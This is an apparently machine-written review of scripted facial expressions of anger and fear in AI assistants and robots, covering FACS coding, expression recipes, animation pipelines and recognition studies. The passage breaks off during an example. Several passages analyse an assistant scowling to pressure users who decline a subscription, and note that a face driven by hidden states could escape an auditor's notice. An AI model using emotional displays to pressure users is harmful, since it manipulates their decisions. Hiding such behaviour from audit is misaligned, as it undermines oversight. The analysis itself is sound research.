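# Scripted facial expressions of anger and fear in AI assistants: whether people read them correctly, and whether they can be used to manipulate

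## What is being asked, and how facial movement is coded

Scripted facial expressions are movements that software produces in an animated or robotic face to make it look angry, afraid or otherwise emotional. For example, a chatbot with an animated face might offer a user a yearly subscription and scowl when they decline, lowering its brows, tightening its eyelids and narrowing its lips. A designer chose that scowl in advance or wrote the rule that triggers it, and the program need not be angry. The question is whether the scowl influences the user and, if so, whether the company has manipulated them.

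The case for worry is short. Psychologists have a catalogue of facial movements and conventional recipes for anger and fear. Software can follow the recipes and people recognise the result, so whoever controls the face can use it to steer people. Put that way it sounds like one claim, but it contains five:

1. The software produces the intended movement.
2. People who see the movement recognise it as anger or fear.
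3. They take it to mean something, for example that the assistant is displeased with them.
4. It changes what they decide or do.
5. The change amounts to manipulation, and it happens in products that people use.

Each of these can be true without the next being true. Software may move a face as planned without observers recognising the emotion. Sato, Namba and colleagues (2022), in *An Android for Emotional Interaction*, cite tests of two earlier androids in which people did not reliably beat chance at recognising fear. A user may see that a chatbot looks angry but give its expression no more weight than an angry emoji. Another may feel scolded but still keep their money. An expression can also change a user's mind without manipulating them. If an assistant's face looks frightened just as its user is about to wire their savings to a fraudster, and the user stops to check, few people would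 object.

There is least research on how recognising an expression affects behaviour. Adams and Weisbuch (2026) argue in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* that psychologists in this field have almost always asked people to label faces and have rarely measured what they do in response. Even in an experiment about approach and avoidance, the participants' task was to label expressions while pushing or pulling a joystick. They labelled anger faster while pushing and fear faster while pulling. A good recognition score therefore does not show that an expression influences people.

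A bad recognition score does not rule out influence either. Adams and Weisbuch also describe work by Winkielman and colleagues, who showed people expressions too briefly for them to notice and looked at how this affected their eating or drinking. If a face can influence someone who never names the emotion, influence does not require recognition. The five steps are the most natural route from a script to a changed decision, but perhaps not the only one.

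Some invented numbers show how few of the users who recognise an expression may change their decision because of it. Suppose 60 of every 100 users recognise the scowl as anger, half of those take it as displeasure with them, and a tenth of those then accept the offer after all. Three users in 100 have changed their decision, which for a product with ten million users is still 300,000 people. But nobody could have worked out from the 60 per cent recognition rate alone whether the result would be three in 100, thirty or zero.

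The term "AI assistant" covers chatbots that only write, voice assistants, and products with an animated or robotic face. The evidence is scattered across these types. Research on emotional pressure in commercial products mostly concerns text, while research on scripted faces mostly takes place in laboratories, with virtual humans (human-like figures on a screen) and androids (robots that look and act like people).

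Sato and colleagues explain that androids and virtual humans combine the liveliness of a real encounter with experimental control. Photographs and recorded videos lack that liveliness, and an experimenter cannot rigorously control what a live actor does. Their android, Nikola, is a head that resembles a young boy and follows a programme accurate to the millisecond. Such faces also suit questions about AI assistants because they already run on scripts, as a product's face would. The results still transfer imperfectly to assistants, because someone who judges pictures of a silicone head for a researcher has no history with it and no decision to make about a subscription.

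### The Facial Action Coding System

These scripts take their vocabulary from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which psychologists developed to describe what a real face has done. Around 1970, the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö identified units of facial action from groups of muscles. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen built on his work and published FACS as a training manual in 1978, then revised it with Joseph Hager in 2002. The Paul Ekman Group, which sells the manual, says on its web page *Facial Action Coding System* that coders should now use only the 2002 version.

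The basic element is the action unit (AU), a single visible movement with a number. AU 4 is the lowering of the brows, and AU 12 is the pull on the lip corners that makes a smile. According to *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* (Cohn and De la Torre, 2014), the units were identified by comparing images of expressions, recording the electrical activity of facial muscles, and stimulating muscles with current to see what moved. The paper counts 33 to 44 units, depending on the version, plus many codes for other movements. UC San Diego's *FACS Overview* counts 46. Units do not correspond one to one with muscles. For example, the ring of muscle around the mouth can funnel the lips (AU 22), tighten them (AU 23) or press them together (AU 24).

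Learning to code takes 50 to 100 hours with a 527-page manual, and certification requires passing a 34-question video exam. According to Rosenberg's *FACS Background*, an introduction by a teacher of the method, the coder switches between watching the video in real time, in slow motion and frame by frame, looking for movement and for the furrows, creases and bulges that a contracting muscle leaves in the skin. The coder then writes down the units that account for the change. Coding one minute of video takes about 100 minutes on average.

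The coder also grades the strength of each movement as A (trace), B (slight), C (marked), D (severe) or E (maximum). Severely lowered brows with a trace of lifting in the upper eyelids are coded as 4D+5A. The same grades apply to machines. Sato and colleagues had a certified coder score Nikola's movements one at a time. The jaw drop reached E, but the pull on the lip corners never rose above A, which seriously limits Nikola's ability to smile.

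Trained coders mostly agree on which facial movements they see. In *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*, two certified coders independently scored videos of people who had smelled odours, undergone social stress or been exposed to cues that make smokers crave nicotine. The coders showed good to excellent agreement on which action units occurred, how strong they were and when they happened.

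In this procedure, the coder never decides what the person feels. Rosenberg notes that researchers often prefer "facial events" to "expressions", because "expression" implies that the face is showing an inner state, and most facial behaviour probably does not. Cohn and De la Torre call the approach sign-based, as opposed to message-based methods, in which observers judge the emotion directly. They point out that FACS itself has no emotion labels. Hypotheses about which units go with which emotion appear in a separate investigator's guide and in other sources.

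EMFACS (Emotion FACS) is a shortcut in which the coder scans a video for combinations of action units that researchers associate with emotions and scores only those. The Paul Ekman Group warns that even EMFACS produces action units that somebody still has to interpret.

The hypothesis linking movements to emotions holds that angry people tend to make certain movements, and that people who see those movements tend to say "anger". Psychologists dispute how far faces reveal emotions, but the designer of a scripted face can largely ignore that dispute, because only the second claim matters for getting the display recognised. Researchers have relied on observers from the start. Adams and Weisbuch complain that the field validates its standard pictures by consensus, so that a face counts as angry if most people call it angry. This is an awkward foundation for a science of emotion, but it is close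 to ideal for a designer who wants a face that customers will call angry.

### The recipes for anger, fear and surprise

A prototype is the set of action units that researchers conventionally assign to an emotion. Sato and colleagues took theirs from EMFACS, and the lists for anger, fear and surprise look like this:

| AU | Movement in plain words | Anger | Fear | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
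| 1 | Inner ends of the eyebrows rise | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | Outer ends of the eyebrows rise | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | Brows lower and draw together | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 5 | Upper eyelids lift, widening the eyes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7 | Eyelids tighten | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 20 | Lips stretch sideways | | ✓ | |
| 23 | Lips tighten | ✓ | | |
| 26 | Jaw drops | | ✓ | ✓ |

A frightened face includes all the movements of a surprised one, but the brows are also drawn together, the eyelids tightened and the lips stretched. If a machine performs those three additional movements too weakly, it in effect displays surprise, even when the script specifies fear.

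Fear also shares three of anger's four units (4, 5 and 7). Among these three emotions, the stretched lips are the only unit unique to fear, and the tightened lips are the only one unique to anger. The brows still help an observer tell the emotions apart, because units change one another's appearance. AU 4 alone lowers the brows into a scowl, but with AUs 1 and 2 it leaves them raised and pulled together.

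These lists are less settled than the table suggests. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) compares five published versions, from Darwin's descriptions to recent cross-cultural work, and traces the table's versions of anger and fear to a 1983 paper by Ekman, Levenson and Friesen. Only the lowered brow appears in all five versions of anger. All five versions of fear share three units, the two brow raisers and the lifted eyelids, which are also the only three shared by all five versions of surprise. One version of fear also includes a sudden backward shift of the whole body, which a face on a screen cannot show.

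### How experimenters score recognition and influence

Most tests of recognition use forced choice, in which the observer sees a face and must pick one label from a short list. Sato and colleagues showed 30 Japanese adults photographs of Nikola displaying six emotions, each photograph twice, with the same six labels underneath. Someone who guesses will be right one time in six, so the chance level is 16.7 per cent. A longer list lowers the chance level, to about 2 per cent with 51 options.

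In a six-label test, a recognition rate of 35 per cent is more than double the chance level, but people still got the answer wrong about two times in three. Barrett and colleagues use a more demanding standard than beating chance. They count 20 to 39 per cent as weak evidence that people reliably read an emotion from a face, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 70 to 90 per cent as strong.

Forced choice also makes faces seem easier to read than they are. Observers can work by elimination, picking a word they have not used yet, and the list gives them words they might never have thought of. In 1993 the psychologist James Russell got people to agree that a frown showed fear by limiting the words they could choose from. Agreement drops when observers supply their own words, a method called free labelling. Barrett and colleagues rate the evidence from forced choice as moderate to strong and that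 from free labelling as weak to moderate.

These tests usually leave out context as well, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. In one set of experiments, observers saw a scowling face as afraid, determined or puzzled depending on the story that came with it. In the subscription case, the refusal provides the context, so a scowl that looks ambiguous in a photograph may be quite clear.

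Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose people who saw an angry face conceded more than people who saw a neutral one, with a d of 0.5. If concessions in each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the angry-face group would have conceded more than a random member of the neutral-face group about 64 per cent of the time.

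Other studies report r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relation. Values of d and r are not directly comparable. For example, with two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24.

A d for recognition and a d for influence also measure different things. Sato and colleagues report a d of 0.90 for Nikola's anger and 6.23 for its surprise. (The anger figure looks too high, because the usual formula for such a test, the reported t value of 2.88 divided by the square root of the 30 participants, gives about 0.53.) Both figures measure how much better than chance people were at labelling photographs. A d for influence would compare the decisions of people who saw the scowl with those of people who did not.

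## How a script becomes a moving face

Before an assistant can scowl at a user who has just declined a yearly subscription, a program called an expression controller has to pick an emotion, look up the action units that go with it, and turn them into settings for that assistant's face. It then plays those settings over a second or two, often while the mouth is also moving to speech. A mistake at any stage changes what the user sees.

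### From emotion label to movement

The simplest way to pick the emotion is with a rule, such as showing anger if the user declines. Some recent systems instead use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Both methods usually produce a single word naming the emotion, which a table converts into action units.

These tables differ from one team to the next. Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, gave expressions to Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it from behind. Roesch, Tamarit and colleagues (2011), in *FACSGen*, built software that makes faces for psychology experiments. Here are their recipes next to Nikola's:

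| Source | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 4+5+7+23 | 1+2+4+5+7+20+26 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 4+5+7+24 | 1+2+4+5 |
| Roesch and colleagues | 9+16+25 | 1+2+5+25+26 |

The anger in the last row is a wrinkled nose, a lowered bottom lip and parted lips, and shares no action unit with the other two. The fear in that row is the usual recipe for surprise with the lips parted. Roesch and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations depart from the complete prototypes, but defend them by saying that actors often produce them. Even if so, "anger" in one system can be a different movement from "anger" in another, so a good recognition score for one is weak evidence about the other.

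The EMFACS recipes also don't specify how strong each movement should be, as Calzolari, Strada and Bottino (2024) point out in *The Quest for Believability*. Mishra and colleagues set every movement to its maximum because they wanted people to notice the robot's expressions.

On a screen, the face is a mesh, a net of points joined into small surfaces. A blendshape is a stored deformation of that mesh, for example the same face with its brows fully lowered. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how far the points move towards their stored positions. When several blendshapes are active, the software adds up the movements:

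position of a point = neutral position + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is the distance and direction that one blendshape moves the point at full strength, and each w is that blendshape's weight. If one shape moves a point on the brow down by 10 mm and another moves it up by 8 mm, weights of 0.6 and 0.5 leave it 2 mm below where it started. This matters for fear, which involves raising and lowering the brows at once.

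Many faces, including Furhat's, use the blendshapes of ARKit, Apple's software kit for augmented reality. *AU-Blendshape for Fine-grained Stylized 3D Facial Expression Manipulation* (2025) counts 51 of them and says that no clear rules connect them to expressions. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) describes how artists reworked the shapes by hand because the standard ones may not match the way a particular person's face moves. Some faces lack a movement altogether, such as the figures in *Customizable Avatars with Dynamic Facial Action Coded Expressions (CADyFACE)* (2024), which cannot wrinkle their noses and so could not perform the anger in the last row of the table.

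A robot's face moves when motors or air-driven actuators pull on its skin. Some newer systems generate video of a face directly. *AUHead* (2026) controls the generated face through action units, and its examples include anger and fear. *Seamless Interaction* (2025) uses action units to control the eyebrows. *LLIA* (2025) instead changes the expression in the still portrait from which it generates the video.

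A timing curve then sets how quickly the movement grows (the onset), how long it stays at its peak and how it fades (the decay). Broekens, Qu and Brinkman (2012), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion Made Easy*, used an onset of 0.4 seconds, a peak of 0.3 and a decay of 0.3, which they based partly on measurements of people's smiles. They kept the movement short to make the expressions harder to recognise, and many participants complained. They recommend one to two seconds in total for real use.

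A talking robot has to use its mouth for both speech and expression. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) describes a silicone head whose software measures the loudness of the voice every 10 milliseconds and sets the jaw to match. While such a robot talks, its open jaw reflects the volume of its voice and cannot also signal fear. Mishra and colleagues avoided this conflict by having the robot pause for about a second between two utterances and only make a face, which they concede is perhaps unnatural. Speech probably interferes with expressions of fear more than anger, because fear's stretched lips and dropped jaw both involve the mouth, while anger's lowered brows can be held through a long sentence.

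A complete anger script for the subscription example might look like this. The numbers are invented. Times are measured from when the user declines, and the assistant starts speaking at 1.1 seconds.

| AU | Movement | Intended FACS grade | Peak weight | Onset | Peak | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Brows lower and draw together | C | 0.6 | 0–0.4 s | 0.4–1.2 s | 1.2–1.6 s |
| 5 | Upper eyelids lift | B | 0.3 | 0–0.4 s | 0.4–1.2 s | 1.2–1.6 s |
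| 7 | Eyelids tighten | C | 0.5 | 0–0.4 s | 0.4–1.2 s | 1.2–1.6 s |
| 23 | Lips tighten | B | 0.4 | 0–0.4 s | 0.4–0.9 s | 0.9–1.1 s |

If the weights rise at a constant rate, AU 4 reaches 0.3 after 0.2 seconds. The lips relax early to free the mouth, so only the brows and eyes look angry for the last half second. The grade is the intensity the designer wants a FACS coder to see, and the weight is the number the software receives. The same weight can look stronger on one face than on another, so the designer has to check the result on each face when setting it.

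### Three older tools

Psychologists who study expressions used to depend on photographs of actors, who typically heard the name of an emotion and posed it as they saw fit. FACSGen gave researchers control over the individual movements. The researcher draws a curve for each action unit, showing how active it is at each moment, and the program applies the curves to a head from FaceGen Modeller, a commercial program for making video game faces. Researchers can save the curves and load them onto another head, so an old man and a young woman can make the same movement. FACSGen's developers had to add their own wrinkles, because FaceGen could not produce them and coders need them to detect some action units.

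Broekens and colleagues wrote for developers who want a working emotional face but don't want to study faces. A developer attaches 18 anchor points to the brows, eyelids, cheeks, nostrils, lips and jaw, and a table lists how far each point moves for each of six emotions. For anger at an intensity of 1, the inner ends of the brows move 12 mm down and 13 mm towards the middle. For fear they move 6 mm up and 8 mm towards the middle. To mix emotions, the developer adds their movements together, so full anger with half-strength fear moves the inner brows 9 mm down and 17 mm towards the middle. Doubling the intensity doubles every distance, and in their test this made people see the intended emotion as 54 per cent stronger.

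This is the closest of the older tools to what a product would need, because it runs live. Another program sends it an event such as "joy, 0.3" and the face responds. But it follows FACS only loosely. Its anger expression keeps the upper eyelids still and lowers the lower ones by a millimetre, although the usual recipe raises the upper lids and tightens the eyelids.

FACSHuman, a later tool, is an open-source set of add-ons to MakeHuman, a free program for modelling human figures. It covers nearly all the action units in the FACS manual. Each unit has its own start, peak and end, and the user can place lights around the head. Its developers, like FACSGen's, intended it for making pictures and videos in advance.

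### Letting a language model pick the expression

None of these tools can determine when a face should look angry, so Mishra and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for that. Their prompt described the task as classifying emotions and listed six numbered options (happy, sad, fear, anger, surprise and neutral). It then gave the last two turns of the conversation and asked for the robot's emotion. The researchers limited the model's answer to a single number to keep it fast, and turned off randomness to keep its answers consistent. The designers had made anger one of the options and decided what it would look like, but they had not decided in advance when the robot would show it.

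The participants sorted emotional pictures on a touchscreen with the robot's help. The researchers turned the pictures translucent whenever the robot discussed them, so that participants would look up. Still, three of the 47 participants looked only at the touchscreen and said afterwards that they had not noticed the robot's face doing anything. Some users would likewise miss the expressions of a face that shares a screen with a subscription form.

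*Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) does not use FACS. Its robot has an abstract cartoon face with 28 adjustable features, and GPT-4 writes the code that animates it. This works well for storytelling, but preparing a 500-word story takes about seven minutes. For live conversation, the researchers therefore had the model build a bank of expressions beforehand, including weak and strong versions of anger and fear. While the user talks, a smaller model reads the transcript five words at a time and either picks an expression from the bank or leaves the face unchanged. Another model then writes the robot's reply and picks an expression to go with it, which the face holds for the first three seconds of speech before returning to neutral.

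Fifteen people tried the conversational version and thought, on average, that the face suited the conversation 75 per cent of the time. Some noticed a lag, and one thought the robot showed far too much emotion when they talked about what they had eaten. The prompt told the model to act as an "empathetic and supportive social robot", and a company that wanted a reproachful assistant could rewrite that line and keep nearly everything else.

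A newer approach controls the face using a language model's hidden states instead of an emotion label. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each step as it produces its reply piece by piece. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from them how pleasant, aroused and dominant the reply is at that point, and moves a robot's face to match. The face began to move after 0.96 seconds, whereas a system that waited for the full reply and then for a label took 10 to 26 seconds. When a reply became more or less pleasant partway through, the face shifted in the right direction 87.5 per cent of the time. With one label for the whole reply, the figure was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

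A manipulative design would be harder to detect if the face followed the model's hidden states. An auditor who reads a product's code can find a rule that makes the face show anger when the user declines. When the face follows hidden states, the code may contain no such rule, even if the model's training has produced the same behaviour.

Some new talking faces don't use a language model to choose expressions. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a program that adds an animated face to a commercial voice assistant without help from the company that runs it. Deskmate captures the audio playing in a browser tab, and in October 2026 it worked with ChatGPT and Grok. It picks the expression from features of the sound, such as average loudness and sudden rises in volume. It does not process the words, so the face could look happy while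 the voice delivers bad news.

Deskmate's expressions are neutral, happy, thinking, surprise and concerned, with no anger or fear. Someone could easily draw a scowl, but the program could not time it to a refusal, because it does not capture the user's voice or interpret what the assistant says. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested Deskmate on users. It is useful for experiments because researchers can randomly show the face to some people and not others without changing the assistant. People may talk differently to a face and get different answers, so such an experiment would measure the combined effect of the face and the changed conversation.

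### Does the face make the intended movement?

Everything so far describes the instructions sent to a face. Someone has to look at the face to find out how it moves in response.

Roesch and colleagues showed four certified FACS coders two-second clips of FACSGen faces, with each movement or combination shown on six different heads. The coders recorded which action units they saw but not their intensity, because Roesch and colleagues expected poor agreement on intensity. The psychometric evaluation described earlier, however, found good to excellent agreement on it. The coders saw most of the movements as scripted, including AU 4 and the combination 4+7+23. But for one anger script, 4+17+23, they missed the raised chin (AU 17) and recorded raised upper eyelids (AU 5) that were not in the script.

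The coders agreed least on AU 20 (stretched lips) and AU 23 (tightened lips). Agreement was still high, at 0.90 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was about 0.97 or higher for everything else. Some coders also recorded pressed lips (AU 24) when they saw either movement. Errors here matter because stretched and tightened lips help observers tell fear from anger.

FACSHuman's developers tested its most-used action units on fifty people without FACS training. Participants saw pairs of pictures, one from the FACS manual and one from FACSHuman, and said whether the two expressions were identical or different. The developers reported that 82 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 96 per cent for the lifted upper eyelid but only 38 per cent for the pressed lips, which Mishra and colleagues used in their anger recipe. The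 developers attributed the low score to the smallness of the movement and the use of still pictures.

Two certified coders then tried to identify 47 single movements from pictures and videos. One got 30 right and the other 40. Neither correctly coded AU 6, the raised cheeks, because the wrinkles at the corners of the eyes were not precise enough, a flaw the developers later corrected. On 54 combinations of action units, they scored 68 and 82 per cent. The weaker coder had less regular practice, so some of the errors were probably coding mistakes rather than faults in the software.

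A blendshape named after an action unit may not look like that action unit on every face. Calzolari and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, used 100 characters whose blendshapes correspond one to one with action units. Half were highly detailed figures from the MetaHuman library, and half were simpler figures from Rocketbox. They gave each character the same nine mixtures of raised cheeks (AU 6) and pulled lip corners (AU 12), plus a neutral face. They then showed the portraits in pairs to 169 volunteers, who chose the happier one in each pair.

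The mixture with both movements at 0.95 ranked among the top three for 88 per cent of the detailed characters but only 52 per cent of the simple ones. Reducing the cheek movement to 0.4 reversed the pattern, to 76 per cent of the detailed characters and 91 per cent of the simple ones. The researchers suggest that a strongly raised cheek looks exaggerated without the wrinkles that should come with it. They left out the full weight of 1 because it visibly distorted some of the simple faces. The study covered only happiness, but lowered brows and tightened eyelids also crease the skin, so expressions of anger may well have the same problem.

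Nikola is a physical robot with 35 actuators, of which 29 move the face, three move the head and three move the eyes. Sato and colleagues' coder confirmed 17 action units in its face. For anger, the lowered brows and lifted upper eyelids reached intensity C (marked) and the tightened eyelids (AU 7) reached D (severe), although the coder found AU 7 hard to tell from raised cheeks (AU 6). For fear, the lip stretch reached only B (slight), so Nikola's frightened mouth, with its dropped jaw, looks similar to its surprised one.

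AU 23 is not among the 17 units. Sato and colleagues write that they left it out, along with the wrinkled nose and raised chin, because of the limits of the silicone skin. Yet they list AU 23 among the units they activated for anger in the photographs for their recognition test. Either they copied the list from EMFACS without adjusting it, or some other actuator produced a rough substitute that the coder never checked. In the first case, participants who labelled Nikola's anger saw only lowered brows and altered eyelids. *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents* again includes AU 23 in Nikola's anger, and *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry*, from 2026, still cites the original check of 17 units.

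Sato and colleagues also tested speed. Thirty people watched videos in which Nikola went from neutral to a full expression in 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 milliseconds, and rated how natural the speed looked. For anger and fear, faster changes generally looked more natural, but ratings also tended to peak at the middle speeds. Surprise looked more natural the faster it appeared, while sadness looked more natural when it appeared more slowly. These results give designers a reason not to spread an angry expression over two seconds, but they do not show that the right speed makes an expression easier to recognise, because the participants knew which emotion they were judging.

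All of Nikola's movements started together in that test. In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions*, researchers took videos of a person, Nikola and a FACSGen face becoming angry or happy, and delayed parts of the upper face by 250 or 500 milliseconds. The 64 volunteers found the delayed faces more uncanny. A robot with one slow actuator in its forehead could therefore make every movement in the anger script and still look eerie.

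## How often people read scripted anger and fear correctly

In tests of scripted faces, people usually recognise both anger and fear more often than they would by guessing. The rates vary widely between tests, from 13 to 96 per cent for anger and from 33 to 74 per cent for fear. Beating chance is only weak evidence that people read an expression reliably. A high percentage is stronger evidence, but it may hold only for one face, one group of people or one list of possible answers. A company that wants an angry expression to work on millions of subscribers needs one that people still recognise when all of these change.

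### Nikola and other androids

Sato and colleagues tested how well people read the facial expressions of their android Nikola, using the six-label test described earlier, which is the simplest kind. The 30 participants had no time limit and were not told whether their answers were right.

Participants scored above the chance level of 16.7 per cent for all six emotions, but by very different margins. The researchers measured each margin with t, the gap between the average score and chance divided by the uncertainty in that average. It was 2.88 for anger and 3.74 for fear, compared with 4.74 for disgust, 10.64 for sadness, 14.58 for happiness and 28.11 for surprise. After a correction for six tests, the p-value for anger was 0.042, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Participants recognised happiness, sadness and surprise significantly more often than anger, fear and disgust.

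These t values are more reliable than the paper's effect sizes, which look too high for both anger and fear. The t values can also be used to estimate the recognition rates for anger and fear, which the paper shows only as bars in a chart. Each of the 30 participants saw each photograph twice and so scored 0, 50 or 100 per cent on it. Few combinations of these scores produce the reported t values. The best fit is 24 or 25 correct answers out of 60 for anger and 29 out of 60 for fear, or about 41 and 48 per cent. The same calculation gives 90 per cent for happiness, which matches the figure that Sato and colleagues state in their text. The rates for anger and fear are well above chance but below half, which puts them at the bottom of the moderate range on the scale that Barrett and colleagues use.

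Sato and colleagues attribute Nikola's lower scores to its weak movements. Even its happy face was recognised less often than human happy faces, which people in an earlier study recognised 98.2 per cent of the time. Weak movement could plausibly explain the results for anger and fear too, because Nikola's lips, which should help people tell the two apart, stretch only slightly and may not tighten at all.

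Earlier androids did worse on fear. Sato and colleagues list eleven whose makers had asked people to label their expressions, but for nine of them nobody tested whether the scores beat chance. Tests of the other two, ROMAN and Geminoid F, did not show that people recognised fear better than chance, and ROMAN's did not show it for disgust either. The studies may only have been too small, but these results make Nikola's success with fear the exception among the androids in that list.

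*Can a Humanoid Face be Expressive?* (Lazzeri, Mazzei and colleagues, 2015) reports a harder test, using FACE, an android with a woman's head and 32 motors. The 15 participants, almost all of them science students at the University of Pisa, chose from 15 labels, including similar ones such as contempt, pain and pity. They could also answer "I do not know". When they watched the robot live, eight of the 15 recognised fear (53 per cent) and five recognised anger (33 per cent). Random guessing would have been correct about 6 per cent of the time.

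In photographs of the same robot, five people recognised fear and two recognised anger, while seven called the angry face disgusted. Only three more people recognised each emotion when they saw the robot live. Lazzeri and colleagues credit the robot's physical presence for the improvement, but everyone saw the photographs first and the live robot last, so practice could also explain it.

### Faces on screens

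People can read animated faces much more accurately. FACSHuman's developers tested the open-source face-modelling tool by showing 43 adults still pictures of six figures, with seven labels to choose from (the usual six emotions and neutral). Participants chose the correct label 85.5 per cent of the time. Of the six emotions, they recognised anger most often (96.2 per cent) and fear least often (73.9 per cent).

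Part of this success comes from how the developers chose the expressions. They took a well-known set of photographs of actors, picked the ones that people had labelled most accurately, and copied the action units in them instead of following a general recipe. The result is probably a good guide to what a company could achieve, since a company can also test many versions of a face and keep the one that customers read best. It is a weaker guide to how well people would read the expression when a developer applies the standard action units for anger to a new face.

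For *Facial Emotion Recognition of Virtual Humans with Different Genders, Races, and Ages*, Durupinar and Kim (2022) animated eight figures (Black and White, male and female, adult and child) with six emotions at five intensities, from a trace to the maximum. They asked 208 online workers in the United States to label the one-second clips. Averaged over all intensities, the workers recognised anger 36 percentage points less often than happiness, and fear 49 points less often. Their average was therefore at most 64 per cent for anger and 51 per cent for fear, even if they recognised happiness every time.

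*Human Recognition of Emotions Expressed by Human-like Avatars on 2D Screens*, a Dutch study by van Haeringen, Otte and Gerritsen, also used videos. One hundred people from western Europe watched 12 animated figures and chose from six labels. The researchers compared the results with eight earlier studies of animated faces and eight of filmed human faces. By the standards of those studies, the figures' anger was easy to recognise, while recognition of their fear and surprise was towards the lower end of the range.

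Across the earlier studies in the comparison, people recognised emotions about equally well on animated and human faces, except for fear, which they recognised significantly more often on animated ones. But results for animated faces varied more from study to study. Recognition was no better in recent studies than in older ones, although Van Haeringen and colleagues had expected newer graphics to explain the variation. They suspect it depends on which facial muscles the animators move and how far. How well people read one company's animated face is therefore a poor guide to how well they will read another's.

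Two of the older tools were tested with ratings instead of a single label. Broekens and colleagues had 19 people rate each expression on ten emotions. Anger made up 57.5 per cent of the total intensity people reported for an angry face, and fear made up 57.6 per cent for a frightened face. These shares are not hit rates. Someone who gives a face four points for anger and one point each for three other emotions clearly thinks the face is angry, but anger's share is only 57 per cent. The list also included "furious", "frustrated" and "evil", which all drew points away from anger.

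Roesch and colleagues asked 20 students to rate 77 FACSGen faces from 0 to 100 on six emotions. The students gave angry faces their highest ratings for anger and frightened faces their highest ratings for fear, and they agreed closely with one another. FACSGen's angry expression shares no action unit with the usual combination for anger, so people may see anger in several quite different facial movements.

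The avatar may not need a human shape either. *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception* (Zhang, Faruk and colleagues, 2025) transferred the expressions of filmed performers to a human figure, a raccoon and a banana, and later added a pig and a shark. In the first round, with four raters, anger and surprise came across well, while fear was among the emotions that caused confusion. In the second, 11 new raters were more confident about anger than about fear. This evidence is weak because the study used so few people and copied expressions from performers rather than scripting them, but it agrees with FACSHuman's.

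| Face | Observers | Task | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola, photographs (Sato and colleagues) | 30 Japanese adults | 6 labels | about 41% | about 48% |
| FACE, live (Lazzeri and colleagues) | 15 people in Italy | 15 labels or "I do not know" | 33% | 53% |
| FACE, photographs (Lazzeri and colleagues) | the same 15 | the same | 13% | 33% |
| FACSHuman, still pictures | 43 adults | 7 labels | 96% | 74% |
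| 8 figures, videos at 5 intensities (Durupinar and Kim) | 208 US adults | 6 labels | at most 64% | at most 51% |
| 12 figures, videos (van Haeringen and colleagues) | 100 western Europeans | 6 labels | high for the field | towards the low end |
| 2 figures, moving (Broekens and colleagues) | 19 Western and Chinese adults | ratings on 10 emotions | 57.5% of perceived intensity | 57.6% of perceived intensity |
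| 77 FACSGen faces, still pictures (Roesch and colleagues) | 20 students | ratings on 6 emotions | anger rated highest | fear rated highest |

People usually read anger more accurately than fear on screens, but they read fear more accurately on the two androids. The androids' skin may explain the difference. Lowered brows and tightened eyelids are easy to draw, but silicone does not crease as real skin does in a scowl. Sato and colleagues note that androids reproduce wrinkles and tension poorly, while a frightened face depends more on large movements such as a dropped jaw.

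### Why people mistake fear for surprise

When people misread a frightened face, they often call it surprised. FACSHuman's developers found that participants confused these two expressions more than almost any other pair, at a rate of 16.7 per cent. This is because the recipe for fear is the recipe for surprise with drawn-together brows, tightened eyelids and stretched lips added.

If this explanation is right, people should mistake fear for surprise more often than the reverse, because a frightened face can look surprised if it loses its extra movements, which a surprised face doesn't have. Van Haeringen and colleagues found this pattern.

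The study by Lazzeri and colleagues happened to test how people read a frightened human face when some of the movements associated with fear are missing. For comparison with their robot, the researchers used photographs of a woman's expressions from a public database. Her frightened face had raised brows, lifted eyelids and an open mouth, but neither lowered brows nor stretched lips. Nine of the 15 participants called it surprise and only three called it fear. Nobody called her surprised face frightened. Only two people answered "surprise" for the live robot's fear expression, which included the missing movements.

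FACSGen's frightened face also lacked all three extra movements, yet the students rated it as more afraid than surprised. This may be because Roesch and colleagues showed them only angry, frightened, happy and neutral faces, so they had no surprised face to compare it with. People can also read the same expression differently on different heads. When Broekens and colleagues applied the same surprised expression to a male and a female figure, people saw about twice as much fear in the female one.

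People confuse anger mainly with disgust and contempt. Van Haeringen and colleagues found that people often mixed up anger and disgust, as they did with FACE's photographs. For someone who wants to pressure a customer, these mistakes are probably less of a problem than fear being read as surprise. A user who sees contempt instead of anger still sees disapproval, but if an assistant shows fear about a bank transfer and the user sees only surprise, most of the warning is lost.

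### The unbiased hit rate

A hit rate, the share of frightened faces that people call frightened, can hide such confusions. In an invented example, observers see 100 frightened faces and 100 surprised ones. They label 60 of the frightened faces as fear, 35 as surprise and five as something else. They also label ten of the surprised faces as fear.

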